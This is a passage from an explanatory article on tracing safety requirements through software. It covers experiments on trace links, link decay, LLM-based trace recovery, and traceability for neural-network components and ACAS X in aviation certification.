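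*Model-based design inspection based on traceability information models and design slicing* (Nejati, 2015), a talk by one of the researchers, gives figures from a case study of software that connects control modules to hardware. The team made 65 links for 30 safety-relevant requirements. Slicing removed about 70% of the operations in the structural diagrams and half of the steps in the activity diagrams. Modelling the system took about 40 person-hours.

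In the controlled experiment, the researchers planted behavioural and structural faults in a design, which master's students then inspected. One group had only the full design, and the other also had the relevant slices. The group with slices made more correct decisions about whether the design met its requirements, was uncertain less often and needed less effort. The abstract by Briand and colleagues describes the differences as significant, and Nejati's slides describe the benefits as strong, but neither source gives their size.

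This experiment is better evidence that traces help protect constraints than the maintenance experiments are, because the researchers measured whether people noticed that a design violated a safety requirement. But the inspectors started from the requirement, whereas an engineer about to change a function starts from the function and may not know that a safety requirement applies to it. The experiment therefore supports the use of links by a reviewer who checks the safety requirements after a change more than their use by the engineer who makes it.

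The method also depends on the links being right. The researchers proved that if a requirement holds in the slice, it holds in the whole design, but the program builds the slice from whatever links it gets. If nobody linked the brakes to the stopping requirement, an inspector who trusts the slice might never look at the brakes.

### Fewer defects where the links are more complete

Experiments last an hour or two, so they can't show whether links improve a product over several years. Patrick Rempel and Mäder looked for such an effect in 24 medium to large open-source projects. For each component, they measured how far the existing links would support a given development activity, and compared this with the number of defects. Mäder summarises the study in his contribution to Antoniol, Cleland-Huang and colleagues' *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017). He writes that traceability "significantly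 affects the defect rate", but doesn't give the size of the effect.

"Affects" implies causation, which a correlation alone doesn't establish. Suppose a project has 20 components. A careful team writes ten of them, links 90% of its requirements and leaves two defects in each component. A hurried team writes the other ten, links 30% and leaves six defects in each. The well-linked components would have a third as many defects as the others, even if nobody had ever opened a link.

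Comparing components within a project, instead of whole projects, helps with part of this problem. The components usually share the project's rules, tools and testing, so differences in how well projects are run can't distort the comparison. Differences between teams, as in the example, or between components can still distort it. A difficult component may be both harder to trace and more likely to have defects.

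There could also be a bias in the other direction. If people who record links diligently also report defects diligently, well-linked components will appear to have more defects than they do, and the true benefit will be larger than the measured one.

The maintenance experiment makes a causal effect more believable because the researchers decided which tasks came with links. Together, the two studies are fairly good evidence that links reduce defects in general. They are weaker evidence that links prevent violations of system-level constraints, because a defect can be anything from a misspelt menu to a lost medical record.

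### Writing the constraints down for an AI model

Many developers now have a language model write their code. Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, tested whether writing down the constraints first helps. They had 72 people use ChatGPT (GPT-4o, a 2024 model) to write a Python function that either suggested meeting times or checked whether limited resources could meet a set of requests. Participants prompted the model and checked its code themselves, unlike in experiments with coding agents.

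One group could start prompting immediately. A second group began by filling in a short template with the goal, inputs, outputs, constraints and assumptions. A third had a longer template that also asked for invariants (properties that must always hold), forbidden behaviour, edge cases and tie-breaking rules. The researchers then ran 33 hidden tests on each program.

The first group failed 21.5 tests on average, the second 19.7 and the third 11.4. Violations of invariants fell the most, from 93% of the relevant tests in the first group to 31% in the third. A system-level constraint is an invariant of the whole system, so this result is encouraging. However, the researchers based the hidden tests partly on plausible rules that the task description didn't mention, and people who had to think about such rules were likely to cover more of them. The longer template's advantage also lost statistical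 significance in a more detailed model after a correction for multiple comparisons.

The participants then had to change their programs to meet a new requirement, for example that no meeting on a Friday may start after 3 p.m. After this change, the three groups averaged 2.3, 4.0 and 4.1 on a five-point scale of test results, so the second group had almost caught up with the third. Eight of the 72 participants broke something that had worked before, four in the third group and two in each of the others. These numbers are too small to tell whether the templates made any difference.

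People without a template also overestimated their programs by about 23 percentage points, while those with the longer template underestimated theirs by 22. Onagh and Nayebi describe this as better calibration. The two errors are about the same size, although underestimating a program is safer.

This experiment studied specifications, not trace links. The participants wrote the constraints themselves and had them at hand a few minutes later. In a large project, somebody else may have written the constraint years ago, and a link is one way to show it to the person writing the prompt.

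### Better links than most projects have

Researchers supplied the links in the experiments on maintenance and impact analysis. The audits of safety-critical projects found that real projects often have worse links, and bad links can hinder developers. *Cost-Effective Traceability Links for Architecture-Level Software Understanding* (Javed, Stevanetic and Zdun, 2015) compared links made by hand with links recovered by software, with or without human help. Developers given the fully automatic links found fewer of the right elements and gave worse answers overall. Links recovered by software with human help worked about as well as handmade ones.

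Whether a link is correct can also depend on its purpose. Niu, Wang and Gupta (2017) asked people to trace the same requirement for one of three purposes: to verify it, to change it or to reuse it in another application. About 20% of the links counted as correct for only one purpose. A team that records links for its auditors may therefore leave out some that an engineer needs when making a change.

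Most of the participants in the inspection and impact experiments were students. Javed and Zdun don't think this distorts their results, because an earlier study of theirs, which included professionals, found no conclusive evidence that experience mattered. That doesn't show that experience has no effect. An experienced engineer may already know the constraint and gain little from a link, or may be better at seeing what the link implies.

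There is very little experimental evidence on whether recorded reasons help engineers, although reasons were what engineers most needed in the TCAS and Ariane 5 examples. Javed and Zdun describe one experiment, by Shahin and colleagues, with a tool that displays design decisions and the rationale for them. The tool improved people's understanding of a design without taking them more time, but only ten people took part. *The Impact of Traceability on Software Maintenance and Evolution* (2021) reviewed 63 studies from 2000 to 2020 and concluded that strong evidence from industry was still needed.

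### No reward for breaking a constraint

Participants in these experiments had nothing to gain from violating a constraint, unlike the engineer with the slow distance check. The faults planted in the inspection experiment were mistakes that no inspector had a reason to want in the design. People may read a link less carefully when it leads to a constraint that stops them from making a function faster.

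A direct test would give engineers a speed target and a function with a tempting but dangerous shortcut. One group would have no trace links, another bare links, and a third links with the reasons. Some tasks should have a shortcut that looks dangerous but is harmless, because otherwise a group that rejected every change would get a perfect score.

Such an experiment would need about 280 engineers, with about 93 in each of three groups. That is roughly four times as many as took part in Mäder and Egyed's experiment. This estimate assumes that each engineer does one dangerous task, that 30% notice the danger without links and 50% notice it with them, and that the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

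## Why do traces decay in large systems, and can software restore them?

On a real project, unlike in these experiments, somebody has to create the links and keep them correct for as long as the system is in use. This usually doesn't happen, and Rempel describes the result as gradual decay.

Part of the problem is the number of possible links. *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* (Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues, 2026) uses a drone-control program called Dronology as a benchmark. Its 57 requirements and 184 code files form 10,488 possible pairs, of which only 393 are true links. An engineer who knows the code can dismiss most of the pairs immediately. But a system with ten times as many requirements and files has over a million pairs, and no single engineer knows all of it.

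Every edit can also make an existing link wrong. If 1% of a project's correct links go wrong each month and nobody repairs them, about 55% are still right after five years. Upward tracing is less reliable than that, because the engineer has to follow several links in a row. If links fail independently, a path of three links, from a function through a low-level and a high-level requirement to the constraint, would still be intact only about one time in six.

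Tools mark links as "suspect" after every change, but keeping the links correct still takes a lot of manual work, as Cleland-Huang and colleagues point out. A team that edits 20 items a day, each with five links, would get 100 suspect links a day. At three minutes per link, checking them would take five hours, so the backlog would grow unless someone spent most of the day on it.

### Who maintains the links, and who benefits?

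For *Collaborative traceability management* (2018), Wohlrab, Knauss and colleagues interviewed 24 people from 15 industrial projects in Sweden and Germany. In a telecoms project with six to eight members, updating the spreadsheet of links was a full-time job for one person. In other projects, changes went unnoticed. A software architect in the car industry said that someone who changes a signal isn't told which requirements link to it, and that this was probably how wrong links arose. Only one of the 15 projects had a plan for tracing from the customer's first requirements to the tests.

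Developers often created the links, but project managers or support staff used them. One interviewee said that developers "complain a lot that they have to think of traceability". The technical head of a software company pointed out that when people don't trust links, they don't use them, and so don't improve them.

Ruiz, Hu and Dalpiaz (2023), in *Why don't we trace?*, surveyed 55 practitioners and interviewed 14. In the survey, 80% said that cost was the main obstacle to better tracing, but only 37% thought that the costs outweighed the benefits. Both answers make sense if the benefits go to people other than those who bear the costs, and one product owner said that this was mostly the case. The survey was small, and the researchers recruited people mainly through LinkedIn, Reddit and email, so the percentages for the whole industry could be quite different. The 20 developers of safety-critical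 systems gave much the same answers as the others, but a group that small would reveal only large differences.

This split between who does the work and who benefits is especially bad for links that protect a constraint. The programmer who chose the ten-second step in the air traffic tool already knows the reason for it, and the person who needs the link may not join the company for another five years.

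### Links that everyone assumed were there

In *When Traceability Goes Awry*, Swedish researchers describe their work with the testing department of a telecoms company that has thousands of developers and millions of lines of code. The department suspected that product quality didn't match the effort it put into testing. To find the requirements with weak tests, the researchers needed links between tests and requirements, which they had wrongly assumed existed.

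The researchers then looked for an indirect way to connect requirements to tests. The company linked its issue reports to requirements. If a report also named the code change that fixed the issue, the researchers could go from the requirement to the report, then to the code change and finally to the tests. But only about 10% of the reports named a code change. The researchers also tried starting from the code changes, because developers had to describe each one in a template that had a field for the issue number. A search of more than four years of changes produced few matches. In a sample of 50, most of the templates came from automatic tools or concerned code clean-ups. The researchers had to abandon their plan.

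The department's managers hadn't noticed the gap because they never needed those links for their own work. *When Traceability Goes Awry* suggests how such a gap might develop. One team adapts a shared component and updates the links it knows about but not another team's, and after many such changes the links no longer match the system. The company also kept its requirements, specifications and code in separate tools that didn't work together. It had good reasons for some of this, having built its own specification system to protect trade secrets and avoid losing data.

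According to the researchers, the company still delivers on time and keeps its customers satisfied, so the academic literature may have overstated the need for traceability. This is a fair point about telecoms, but it is weak evidence about safety because the company's products include billing and mobile payment systems, where a failure costs money but doesn't usually endanger lives. The company's own testers also had doubts about quality.

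### From shared words to language models

Trace recovery means reconstructing missing links after development, by hand or with software. Since the 1990s, researchers have written programs that do this by comparing texts. The simplest ones count the words in each requirement and each code file, and propose a link if the two use similar words. In the air traffic tool, the high-level requirement mentions shortcuts, aircraft and nautical miles, but the function is called find_conflict and takes two paths as input. They share no important words, so such a program would probably miss the link.

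Newer programs use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. One such program, LiSSA, picks the 20 code files whose embeddings are closest to the requirement's, then asks a language model about each one. It misses any link to a file outside those 20. On iTrust, the medical records application from Mäder and Egyed's experiment, the first step finds only 152 of the 286 true links, so even a perfect language model couldn't find more than 53% of them.

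Researchers judge these programs by recall and precision, as in the impact analysis experiments. Here, recall is the share of true links that a program finds, and precision is the share of its proposed links that are true. It is easy to score well on either one alone. A program that proposes every possible pair has perfect recall, and one that proposes only the most obvious link will probably have perfect precision.

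Banerjee and colleagues removed the preselection. They gave GPT-5, a language model from August 2025, one requirement at a time together with all the code files, and told it to prefer false links to missed ones. On average over three benchmarks, it achieved 80.9% recall and 17.8% precision. Without the instruction to prefer false links, recall was 50.4% and precision was 43.5%.

They also tried a debate among three GPT-5 agents. One argued that certain files belonged to the requirement, another argued that certain files didn't, and each replied to the other before the third decided. With the same instruction to prefer false links, the debate reached 71.0% recall and 24.5% precision.

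In *How Requirements Quality Makes (or Breaks) Traceability Link Recovery*, Hey and Frattini (2026) ran a word-counting program, an older method, as a baseline on iTrust and eTour, a tourism application.

| Method | eTour recall | eTour precision | iTrust recall | iTrust precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 43% | 56% | 23% | 21% |
| LiSSA (20 closest files, then GPT-4o) | 73% | 41% | 45% | 20% |
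| GPT-5 reads all the code | 87% | 24% | 86% | 12% |
| GPT-5 agents debate | 83% | 32% | 79% | 15% |

Recall has improved greatly, especially on iTrust, but precision has fallen. The word-counting results overstate how well that program performs, because Hey and Frattini tuned it on the correct answers. Models newer than GPT-5 may do better on both recall and precision.

It is less clear how well this works for the large systems where links decay fastest. eTour and iTrust each have fewer than 15,000 lines of code, so a model can process either in one go. The telecoms company has millions of lines. A recovery program for a system of that size may have to preselect files again, which would lose some true links before the model processes them.

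### Why a missed link costs more than a false one

Suppose a project has 100 true links and uses the debate to recover them. At 71.0% recall, the debate finds 71 and misses 29. Only 24.5% of the links it proposes are correct, so it proposes about 290 (71 ÷ 0.245), of which about 219 are false. If GPT-5 reads all the code without a debate, it finds 81 true links and misses 19, but proposes about 374 false ones.

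At one minute each, a reviewer can check the debate's 290 proposals in just under five hours. The three benchmarks have about 4,740 possible pairs for every 100 true links, and the 29 missed links could be anywhere among the remaining 4,450 or so. Checking all of those would take about 74 hours.

Missing a link to a safety constraint can also let a dangerous change through, as in change impact analysis. If the software misses the link from the distance check to the separation rule, an engineer who wants a longer time step finds no constraint and may conclude that none exists.

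A team leader in Wohlrab and colleagues' study would rather have no link than a wrong one, because without a link he can search another way. But he will only search if he knows there is something to find, and the engineer with the slow distance check doesn't know there is. False links still do harm if they reach the engineers, because people will soon stop following links if three out of four lead to nothing useful.

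Recovery is also harder when a constraint depends on many parts of a system. If a constraint depends on five functions, and the software has an independent 71% chance of finding each link, it finds all five links only 18% of the time.

Dronology has a more extreme case, a requirement that every waypoint must have a longitude, a latitude and an altitude. So many parts of the program handle positions that this requirement has true links to 76 of the 184 files. GPT-5 found 28 of them when told to prefer false links to missed ones, and only two without that instruction. Just two files implement the rule that each drone may carry out only one flight plan at a time, and GPT-5 found both even without the instruction. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that requirements that cut across a system are intrinsically harder to trace. Many system-level constraints are of this kind, so software may recover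 the most important links least well.

### How the wording affects recovery

Hey and Frattini examined 189 use cases (step-by-step descriptions of how people use a system) from eTour and iTrust. They tested whether 16 features of the text affected five recovery methods, and 13 had at least a weak effect, although the threshold for this was generous. Recovery worked less well when steps were long, when sentences used pronouns to refer back to something, and when several use cases each described part of the same function. Implementation details, which textbooks tell people to leave out of requirements, seemed to help slightly, probably because they introduce words that also occur in the code.

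Negative sentences made recovery worse, which could be a problem for safety constraints because many are prohibitions. For example, TCAS must not create near misses, and the Mars lander's software was not supposed to use its touchdown sensors early. Hey and Frattini didn't study safety constraints separately, but it would be easy to test whether recovery improves when engineers add a positive version of each prohibition.

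Comments in the code can mislead the software as well. The developers of eTour documented it in Italian, and the English translation contains mistakes, including a comment that reverses the condition for an empty result. Banerjee and colleagues argue that a language model is vulnerable to such errors because it relies on comments to understand the code. Comments also go out of date when somebody changes the code without updating them, so a recovered link can be wrong for the same reason as an old manual one.

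### Can people correct the proposals?

Someone has to review the 290 proposals and discard the false ones. *Second-Guessing in Tracing Tasks Considered Harmful?* (Chitre, Hayes and Dekhtyar, 2018) summarises earlier experiments on how well people do this. Analysts usually improved a poor starting list of links a lot, but tended to make a good one worse by removing true links and adding false ones. The accuracy of the starting list had no significant effect on the recall of the final one.

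A likely explanation is that people replace the software's judgement with their own, so the result depends mostly on how well they trace. If so, making the recovery software more accurate won't help much once it traces better than the people who check it.

The analysts were also wrong more often when they took unusually long over a link or reversed a decision, though there were too few data to be sure. Chitre and colleagues therefore built warnings about both habits into a tracing tool and tried it on 14 students. The nine who got warnings averaged 96% recall, and the five who didn't averaged 78%. This comparison is weak evidence because the groups were tiny and considerably more people had dropped out of the one without warnings. It is also doubtful whether people should make such decisions faster, since they probably hesitate over the difficult links and would still find them difficult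 if they hurried.

Precision was poor in both groups. Even in the group with warnings, only 16% of the links in the final lists were correct. The students were tracing somebody else's software, and developers would presumably do better on their own system. But the developers in Wohlrab and colleagues' study already complained about the links they had to create.

### Learning from earlier changes

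Recovery software can also learn from the links that engineers made in earlier work. *Supporting Change Impact Analysis Using a Recommendation System* (Borg, Wnuk and colleagues, 2016) describes ImpRec, a tool that does this for a company that makes safety-critical automation systems. When a new issue report arrives, ImpRec suggests which development artefacts other than source code the fix might affect. It bases its suggestions on the text of the report and on traces from past issues.

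Borg and colleagues tested ImpRec by replaying 12 years of the company's issue reports. Its first ten suggestions included about 40% of the artefacts that a fix actually affected. The researchers then gave ImpRec to two development teams on different continents, and the developers said in interviews that they found it valuable.

If a fix affects five documents, ImpRec's first ten suggestions would include two of them on average. This gives an engineer a quick start, especially in an unfamiliar part of the system, but it would be dangerous to stop there. ImpRec also learns from what engineers recorded in the past, so if they regularly forgot to check a certain safety requirement, it has few examples showing that the requirement matters.

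### Recover everything, or maintain fewer links?

Trace recovery takes much less work than checking every pair by hand, and a team can repeat it after each change, but each new run can produce new false links for somebody to reject. *The Impact of Traceability on Software Maintenance and Evolution* lists 32 tools that support tracing, but notes that it is still hard to tell whether the investment is worthwhile.

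Recovery also can't restore reasons that nobody wrote down. A language model might correctly link the distance check to the separation rule, and even guess that the time step is related to fast aircraft. But if the calculation behind the ten seconds is missing from the documents, the engineer has to redo it.

Another option is to record links while people work. Cleland-Huang and colleagues describe a method in which developers tag each work request with the code they changed for it. At that moment the developer still knows what the change is for, so the link costs a few seconds. The telecoms company's template was meant to work in a similar way, which shows that a field in a form isn't enough if nobody needs the answer. Participants in a discussion that Antoniol and colleagues report saw a possible reason. A developer who links a code change to an issue gets an immediate benefit, because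 the issue is closed, whereas the benefit of traceability may not come until certification. (Some newer tools refuse to compile code if a link is missing.)

Links recorded this way can also lead to the reason for a change without leading to the rule the code must satisfy. Suppose an engineer lengthens the air traffic tool's time step in response to a work request that says "conflict check too slow". The tag correctly links the new code to the request, and anyone who follows it will learn that the longer step was meant to save time. They won't find the separation rule unless somebody has also linked the function to it.

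The third option is to maintain fewer links. *When Traceability Goes Awry* favours this, and advises companies to put maintenance of the chosen links on the same task list as everything else and to treat missing links as overdue work. If 50 of a project's 1,000 requirements concern safety and each requirement has about the same number of links, maintaining only the safety links reduces the upkeep by about 95%. The team then has time to write down the reasons too. The risk, as with Cleland-Huang's proposal to concentrate on hazards, is that the team leaves out a requirement that nobody yet considers dangerous.

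For system-level constraints, it is probably best to maintain a small set of links by hand, with a reason recorded for each, and to use recovery software to look for missing ones. The software is likely to be more practical when an engineer is about to change one function than when a team is reconstructing every link, because the engineer only needs to compare one file with each requirement. In Dronology that makes 57 pairs instead of 10,488, few enough to check by hand in about an hour. Banerjee and colleagues tested only the opposite direction, from each requirement to the code, so it is unclear how many constraints a language model would find starting from a file.

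## Where does the trace end when a function is learned from data?

Recovery software needs a piece of code that it can link to a requirement. A learned component is one whose behaviour comes from training on data. Its code reveals very little about what it does, because most of that code just multiplies and adds numbers. The behaviour depends on the weights, often hundreds of millions of them, which a training program sets.

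### The missing level

Aravantinos and Diehl argue that a function that needs a neural network usually can't have low-level requirements. If engineers could break "recognise pedestrians" down into precise steps, they could program the steps themselves. Computer vision engineers tried this for decades, until networks that learned their own way of dividing up the problem did better.

This is a good argument about vision, but it doesn't apply to every network. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes a Collins Aerospace tool that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins used a small neural network instead of an algorithm that needs a lot of computing. In a case like this, engineers can write low-level requirements for the algorithm and compare the network's outputs with the algorithm's, although they still can't link a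 requirement to any particular weight.

Structural coverage analysis, which teams use under DO-178C to find unexplained code, also fails for neural networks. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that nearly every neuron takes part in every calculation, so a single test can reach 100% coverage. The analysis would show no problem even if the network had learned behaviour that nobody wanted.

### One training step, many requirements

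To train a network, engineers define a loss function, which measures how wrong the network's answers are. A program then adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the average loss over the training examples. The loss is only a proxy for the requirement. For a requirement like "Stop for pedestrians", which is about what happens on the road, the loss might measure how far the network's answers are from the labels on a set of photographs.

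An engineer who edits the distance check in the air traffic tool leaves the rest of the code unchanged. But a training step can change nearly all of the network's weights, and the same weights help it recognise pedestrians, cyclists and traffic lights. After every training step, engineers doing change impact analysis therefore have to assume that anything the network does may have changed.

Suppose 2% of the people in the training images are pushing bicycles. The average loss is then

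L = 0.98 × L(others) + 0.02 × L(bicycles)

Some adjustments reduce the loss for both groups. Others reduce it for everyone else but raise it for people with bicycles, and the average still falls as long as the rise is less than 49 times (0.98 ÷ 0.02) the reduction. Training can therefore improve the average by making results worse for a small group, without any engineer deciding to do so.

The engineers might not notice it in their tests either. In this invented example, they retrain the network and try both versions on 10,000 images, each showing one person.

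| Person in the image | Images | Version 1 finds | Version 2 finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking by day | 8,000 | 7,600 (95%) | 7,840 (98%) |
| Walking at night | 1,800 | 1,620 (90%) | 1,674 (93%) |
| Pushing a bicycle | 200 | 180 (90%) | 140 (70%) |
| All | 10,000 | 9,400 (94.0%) | 9,654 (96.5%) |

Version 2 finds 254 more people overall but misses 60 people with bicycles, where version 1 missed 20. Even if it missed all 200, its average would be 95.1%, still better than version 1. A team with a target for average accuracy would release version 2. (The woman killed by Uber's test car was pushing a bicycle.)

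### Substitutes for low-level requirements

In 2018, Aravantinos and Diehl proposed a traceability chain for learned components that keeps the high-level requirements and replaces most of what is below them.

| Classical software | Learned component |
|---|---|
| Low-level requirements and software architecture | Training data, network architecture and learning configuration |
| Source code | Code of the finished network, and its weights |
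| Tests of high-level requirements | Validation and test data |
| Tests of low-level requirements | None |

The learning configuration covers everything that affects training other than the data and the architecture, such as the loss function, the random seed, and the hardware and software versions. The data, architecture and configuration together should determine the trained network uniquely.

This fits DO-178C's definition of low-level requirements surprisingly well, since the training program can produce the weights from these three items "without further information". But engineers also check code against low-level requirements, by reading what a function should do and comparing it with what it does. Nobody can look through a million images and work out whether the network will recognise a person with a bicycle.

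Aravantinos and Diehl point out that engineers can't expect a network to pass every test, so someone has to decide how many failures are acceptable. The table of people and bicycles suggests making this decision separately for each group.

Some parts of the learning configuration can have ordinary trace links. Suppose the engineers count every bicycle image ten times when they compute the loss. Bicycle images' share of the total weight rises from 2% to about 17%, and their loss can then rise by at most 4.9 times as much as the loss for the other images falls. The factor of ten is a design decision, like the ten-second step in the air traffic tool. Setting it back to one may well improve the average accuracy, so an engineer needs to find the recorded reason for the factor before changing it.

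### Linking images to requirements

Aravantinos and Diehl use the example "The function shall recognize obstacles in urban context". If the car will only drive in cities, every training image would be urban and would link to this one requirement. The links would be correct, but they wouldn't show why any particular image is in the data.

They therefore put a domain coverage model between the requirement and the data. This model divides "urban" into parts such as one-way streets and roundabouts. Each image links to its part, and each part links to the requirement. Writing the model can also expose misunderstandings, for example about whether a motorway inside the city limits counts as urban. The labels may need similar treatment. If the network has to report where a pedestrian is, the data should include pedestrians in the middle and at the edge of the picture.

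If an entry in the model has no matching training images, the team has found a gap in its data. For example, an entry for people crossing away from a crosswalk could prompt a team to check whether its images include any. But somebody has to think of the entry first, just as somebody has to think of the hazards in a fault tree.

The right level of detail for the model is hard to know in advance. A part linked to too many images is too broad to justify any of them, but if each part has too few, the team will never cover all the parts. Aravantinos and Diehl don't give a number for either limit, and they accept that engineers may have to write or revise the model after collecting the data.

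Small groups also give unreliable test results. A network that really finds 90% of people will miss at least three out of ten about 7% of the time. In a test with 50 groups of ten images, three or four groups would therefore look alarming by chance.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) develops this step further with a process for specifying a learned component's operational design domain, the range of conditions it should work in. The researchers applied the process to PYCASX, a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks for compression, and produced a more detailed specification than others had for the same use. The extra detail is useful for tracing only if there are enough data for each part.

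### Linking each version to the one before

Links to the data don't explain why the network has twelve layers, or why training stopped when it did. Engineers mostly choose these settings by trial and error. In theory, a program could link each weight to the training images that influenced it most, but a reviewer still couldn't interpret the weight.

Aravantinos and Diehl therefore suggest tracing the engineers' decisions instead. The team chooses a metric of the network's quality and links each new version to the previous one and its score. A reviewer can then check that every change was an improvement. If the team changes the metric during the project, it has to re-check the whole chain.

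This makes the choice of metric very important. If the metric is average accuracy, the trace will show version 2 of the pedestrian network as a justified improvement on version 1, even though the change is harmful.

Aravantinos and Diehl do say that the metric should suit the function. For example, the metric might allow the network to mistake a car for a pedestrian, but not a pedestrian for a car. A team could also use the domain coverage model to score each group separately. If the three groups in the example counted equally, version 1 would score 91.7% and version 2 would score 87.0%, so a reviewer would see that the network had become worse.

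They also admit that developers can cheat by presenting their last trial as their first, or by leaving out the versions in between. To prevent this, developers could be required to start from a catalogue of simple networks and add only one layer at a time. But some networks improve only after several more layers are added, so this rule could block good designs. Suppliers may also be unwilling to hand over a history that reveals their trade secrets.

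Hidden trials matter because the best of many versions may owe its score to luck. Suppose a team trains 20 versions, each with a true detection rate of 94% of people and with independent errors. On a validation set of 1,000 images, the best of the 20 would typically score about 95.4%. A reviewer who saw only that version would mistake the extra 1.4 points for progress. The usual protection, which Aravantinos and Diehl include, is a separate test set that the team uses only once, after the last trial.

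### Should links go inside the network?

Markus Borg, Cristofer Englund and Boris Durán had raised the question a year earlier, in a contribution to Antoniol and colleagues' collection on traceability. They asked whether, when a neural network implements a requirement to stop for pedestrians, the trace links must point to specific parts of the network or can stop at the training examples, perhaps a million images of people crossing the road. They also considered ending the trace at a "safety cage" around the network.

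Aravantinos and Diehl ended the trace at the data and the engineers' decisions because nobody could interpret the inside of a network well enough to trace further. The computer safety conference SAFECOMP rejected their paper in 2019, and they published the reviews with it. One reviewer liked the version-to-version traces but objected that the domain coverage model gives no confidence that the trained network will meet its requirement. Another complained that the paper describes what a metric should be like without proposing or evaluating one.

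The first objection is correct. It also applies to ordinary trace links, but a reviewer can follow those to the function and read it. For a learned component, the link leads to a set of images, and even a well-balanced set could produce a network that misses 30% of people with bicycles.

Another weakness of links to data is that they don't show what else a change might affect. Suppose the self-driving car still brakes for plastic bags, and the perception team adds 5,000 images of bags labelled as harmless and retrains the network. An engineer can trace these images up to a requirement that the car must not brake without cause. However, retraining may also have made the network miss children in white raincoats, and no link connects the bag images to the detection of children.

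Upward tracing shows why the images are there, but not what else they affect. The engineer therefore has to retest every part of the domain coverage model, which is at least a good checklist.

Safety cases can record such doubts. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety-case templates for autonomous systems with learned components, on behalf of the British defence laboratory Dstl. The templates include "defeaters", reasons why a claim might not be supported. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a test in which the network misses people with bicycles, while an undercutting defeater is only a reason to doubt the claim.

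By this definition, not knowing whether the training data included people with bicycles is an undercutting defeater for the claim that the network recognises them. The team would have to resolve this doubt before relying on the claim. Complete links to the data would remove the doubt, but the team would still need test results to support the claim.

### What aviation guidance covers

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also treats the data and the learning process as the things to trace. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) writes that the behaviour of machine-learning systems may be hard to describe fully through the "flow-down of requirements", and that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and the learning process behind it.

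EASA published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, companies should document the training, validation and test data and check their quality. Companies should also record the whole process, from collecting the raw data to deploying the network, so that engineers can trace how each version was made and look for the cause of an anomaly.

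Companies also have to trace the last step, from the trained network to the one on the aircraft. Engineers train networks on powerful computers, but an aircraft's computers are much more limited, so the network may need converting. Under the guidance, the company documents any conversion and shows that it hasn't made the network's behaviour worse.

None of this is a binding rule yet. EASA describes Issue 02 as a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance, although it may refer to those objectives in individual certification projects. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 for comment until 12 August. The proposal adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and operations without a human present.

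EASA had already proposed formal rules in November 2025. As AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026, the comment period had closed in March and EASA had not yet responded to the comments. The agency plans a second proposal to apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has been working since 2019 on an aviation standard for machine learning, known as both ED-324 and ARP6983. In *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, the committee acknowledged that engineers can't directly link the details a machine learns in training to what the system is supposed to do.

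The draft therefore introduces a "machine learning constituent", which consists of one or more models and the data processing they need. Conventional system development continues down to this constituent, and a separate process for data and training covers the work below it. The committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* web page still lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

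The first edition will cover only networks that are trained beforehand on labelled data and don't change in use. It will also cover software only up to Level C, which excludes the most safety-critical software, at Levels A and B. EASA doesn't initially accept learned components at those levels either.

These limits keep the missing low-level requirements from causing trouble where an error would be most dangerous, but they also mean that early approvals provide little evidence that the problem has been solved. Collins and the FAA agreed on how to show that the cruising-altitude network complies with the rules, but this tool is at Level D, where DO-178C has no objectives for low-level requirements. Level C will be a harder test because it does have them.

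According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA has a more basic concern that the ED-324 draft concentrates too much on how companies develop a network and too little on the network they deploy. The FAA expects companies to set requirements for properties such as expected error and sensitivity to small changes in the input, then show that the deployed network meets them.

This is close to the SAFECOMP reviewer's objection, and the pedestrian example supports it. A company could document the data and training of version 2 perfectly and still release a network that misses 30% of people with bicycles. It would discover this only by testing the network on that group separately.

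## What can check a learned component that cannot be traced inside?

Testing a network on separate groups of images covers only the groups that somebody thought of. Engineers have been able to check much more in aircraft collision avoidance, because they can write the main constraint as a formula. Two aircraft must never come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time.

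### From written rules to an optimised table

People wrote the rules of TCAS II, such as the 600-foot rule, and could record the reason for each one. Its successor, ACAS X, relies mainly on a table that a computer calculates. For each combination of heights, speeds, distance and previous advisory, the table lists a score for every possible advisory. ACAS X issues the advisory with the best score, subject to some extra rules, and interpolates when a situation falls between entries.

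To produce the scores, the designers set a large penalty for a near collision and a small one for each advisory. They also write a probabilistic model of how the aircraft may move from one moment to the next. A program then finds the advisory with the lowest expected penalty using dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of an encounter.

Here is an invented entry. A near collision costs 10,000 points and an advisory costs 20. Another aircraft is climbing towards the airliner, and the model gives a probability p that it will keep climbing instead of levelling off. An immediate advisory leaves a 0.1% risk of a near collision. If ACAS X waits and the aircraft keeps climbing, a late advisory leaves a risk of 1%. The expected penalties are

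advise now: 20 + 0.001 × 10,000 = 30

wait: p × (20 + 0.01 × 10,000) = 120p

Waiting is better if p is below 25%. If the model puts p at 30%, waiting costs 36 and ACAS X issues the advisory.

Now suppose pilots complain about needless alerts, and an engineer doubles the penalty for an advisory to 40. After the change, the expected penalty is 50 for advising and 0.3 × 140 = 42 for waiting, so the entry switches to waiting. The risk of a near collision in this situation rises from 0.1% to 0.3%. The engineer may never have looked at this entry or any of the others that the change switched.

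The score of 36 has no requirement of its own because nobody chose it, but engineers can trace what people did choose. The penalty for an advisory links to the constraint against disrupting pilots, and the penalty for a near collision links to the hazard. The assumption behind the 600-foot rule, that most climbing aircraft are about to level off, becomes the probability p, which engineers can justify and compare with radar data.

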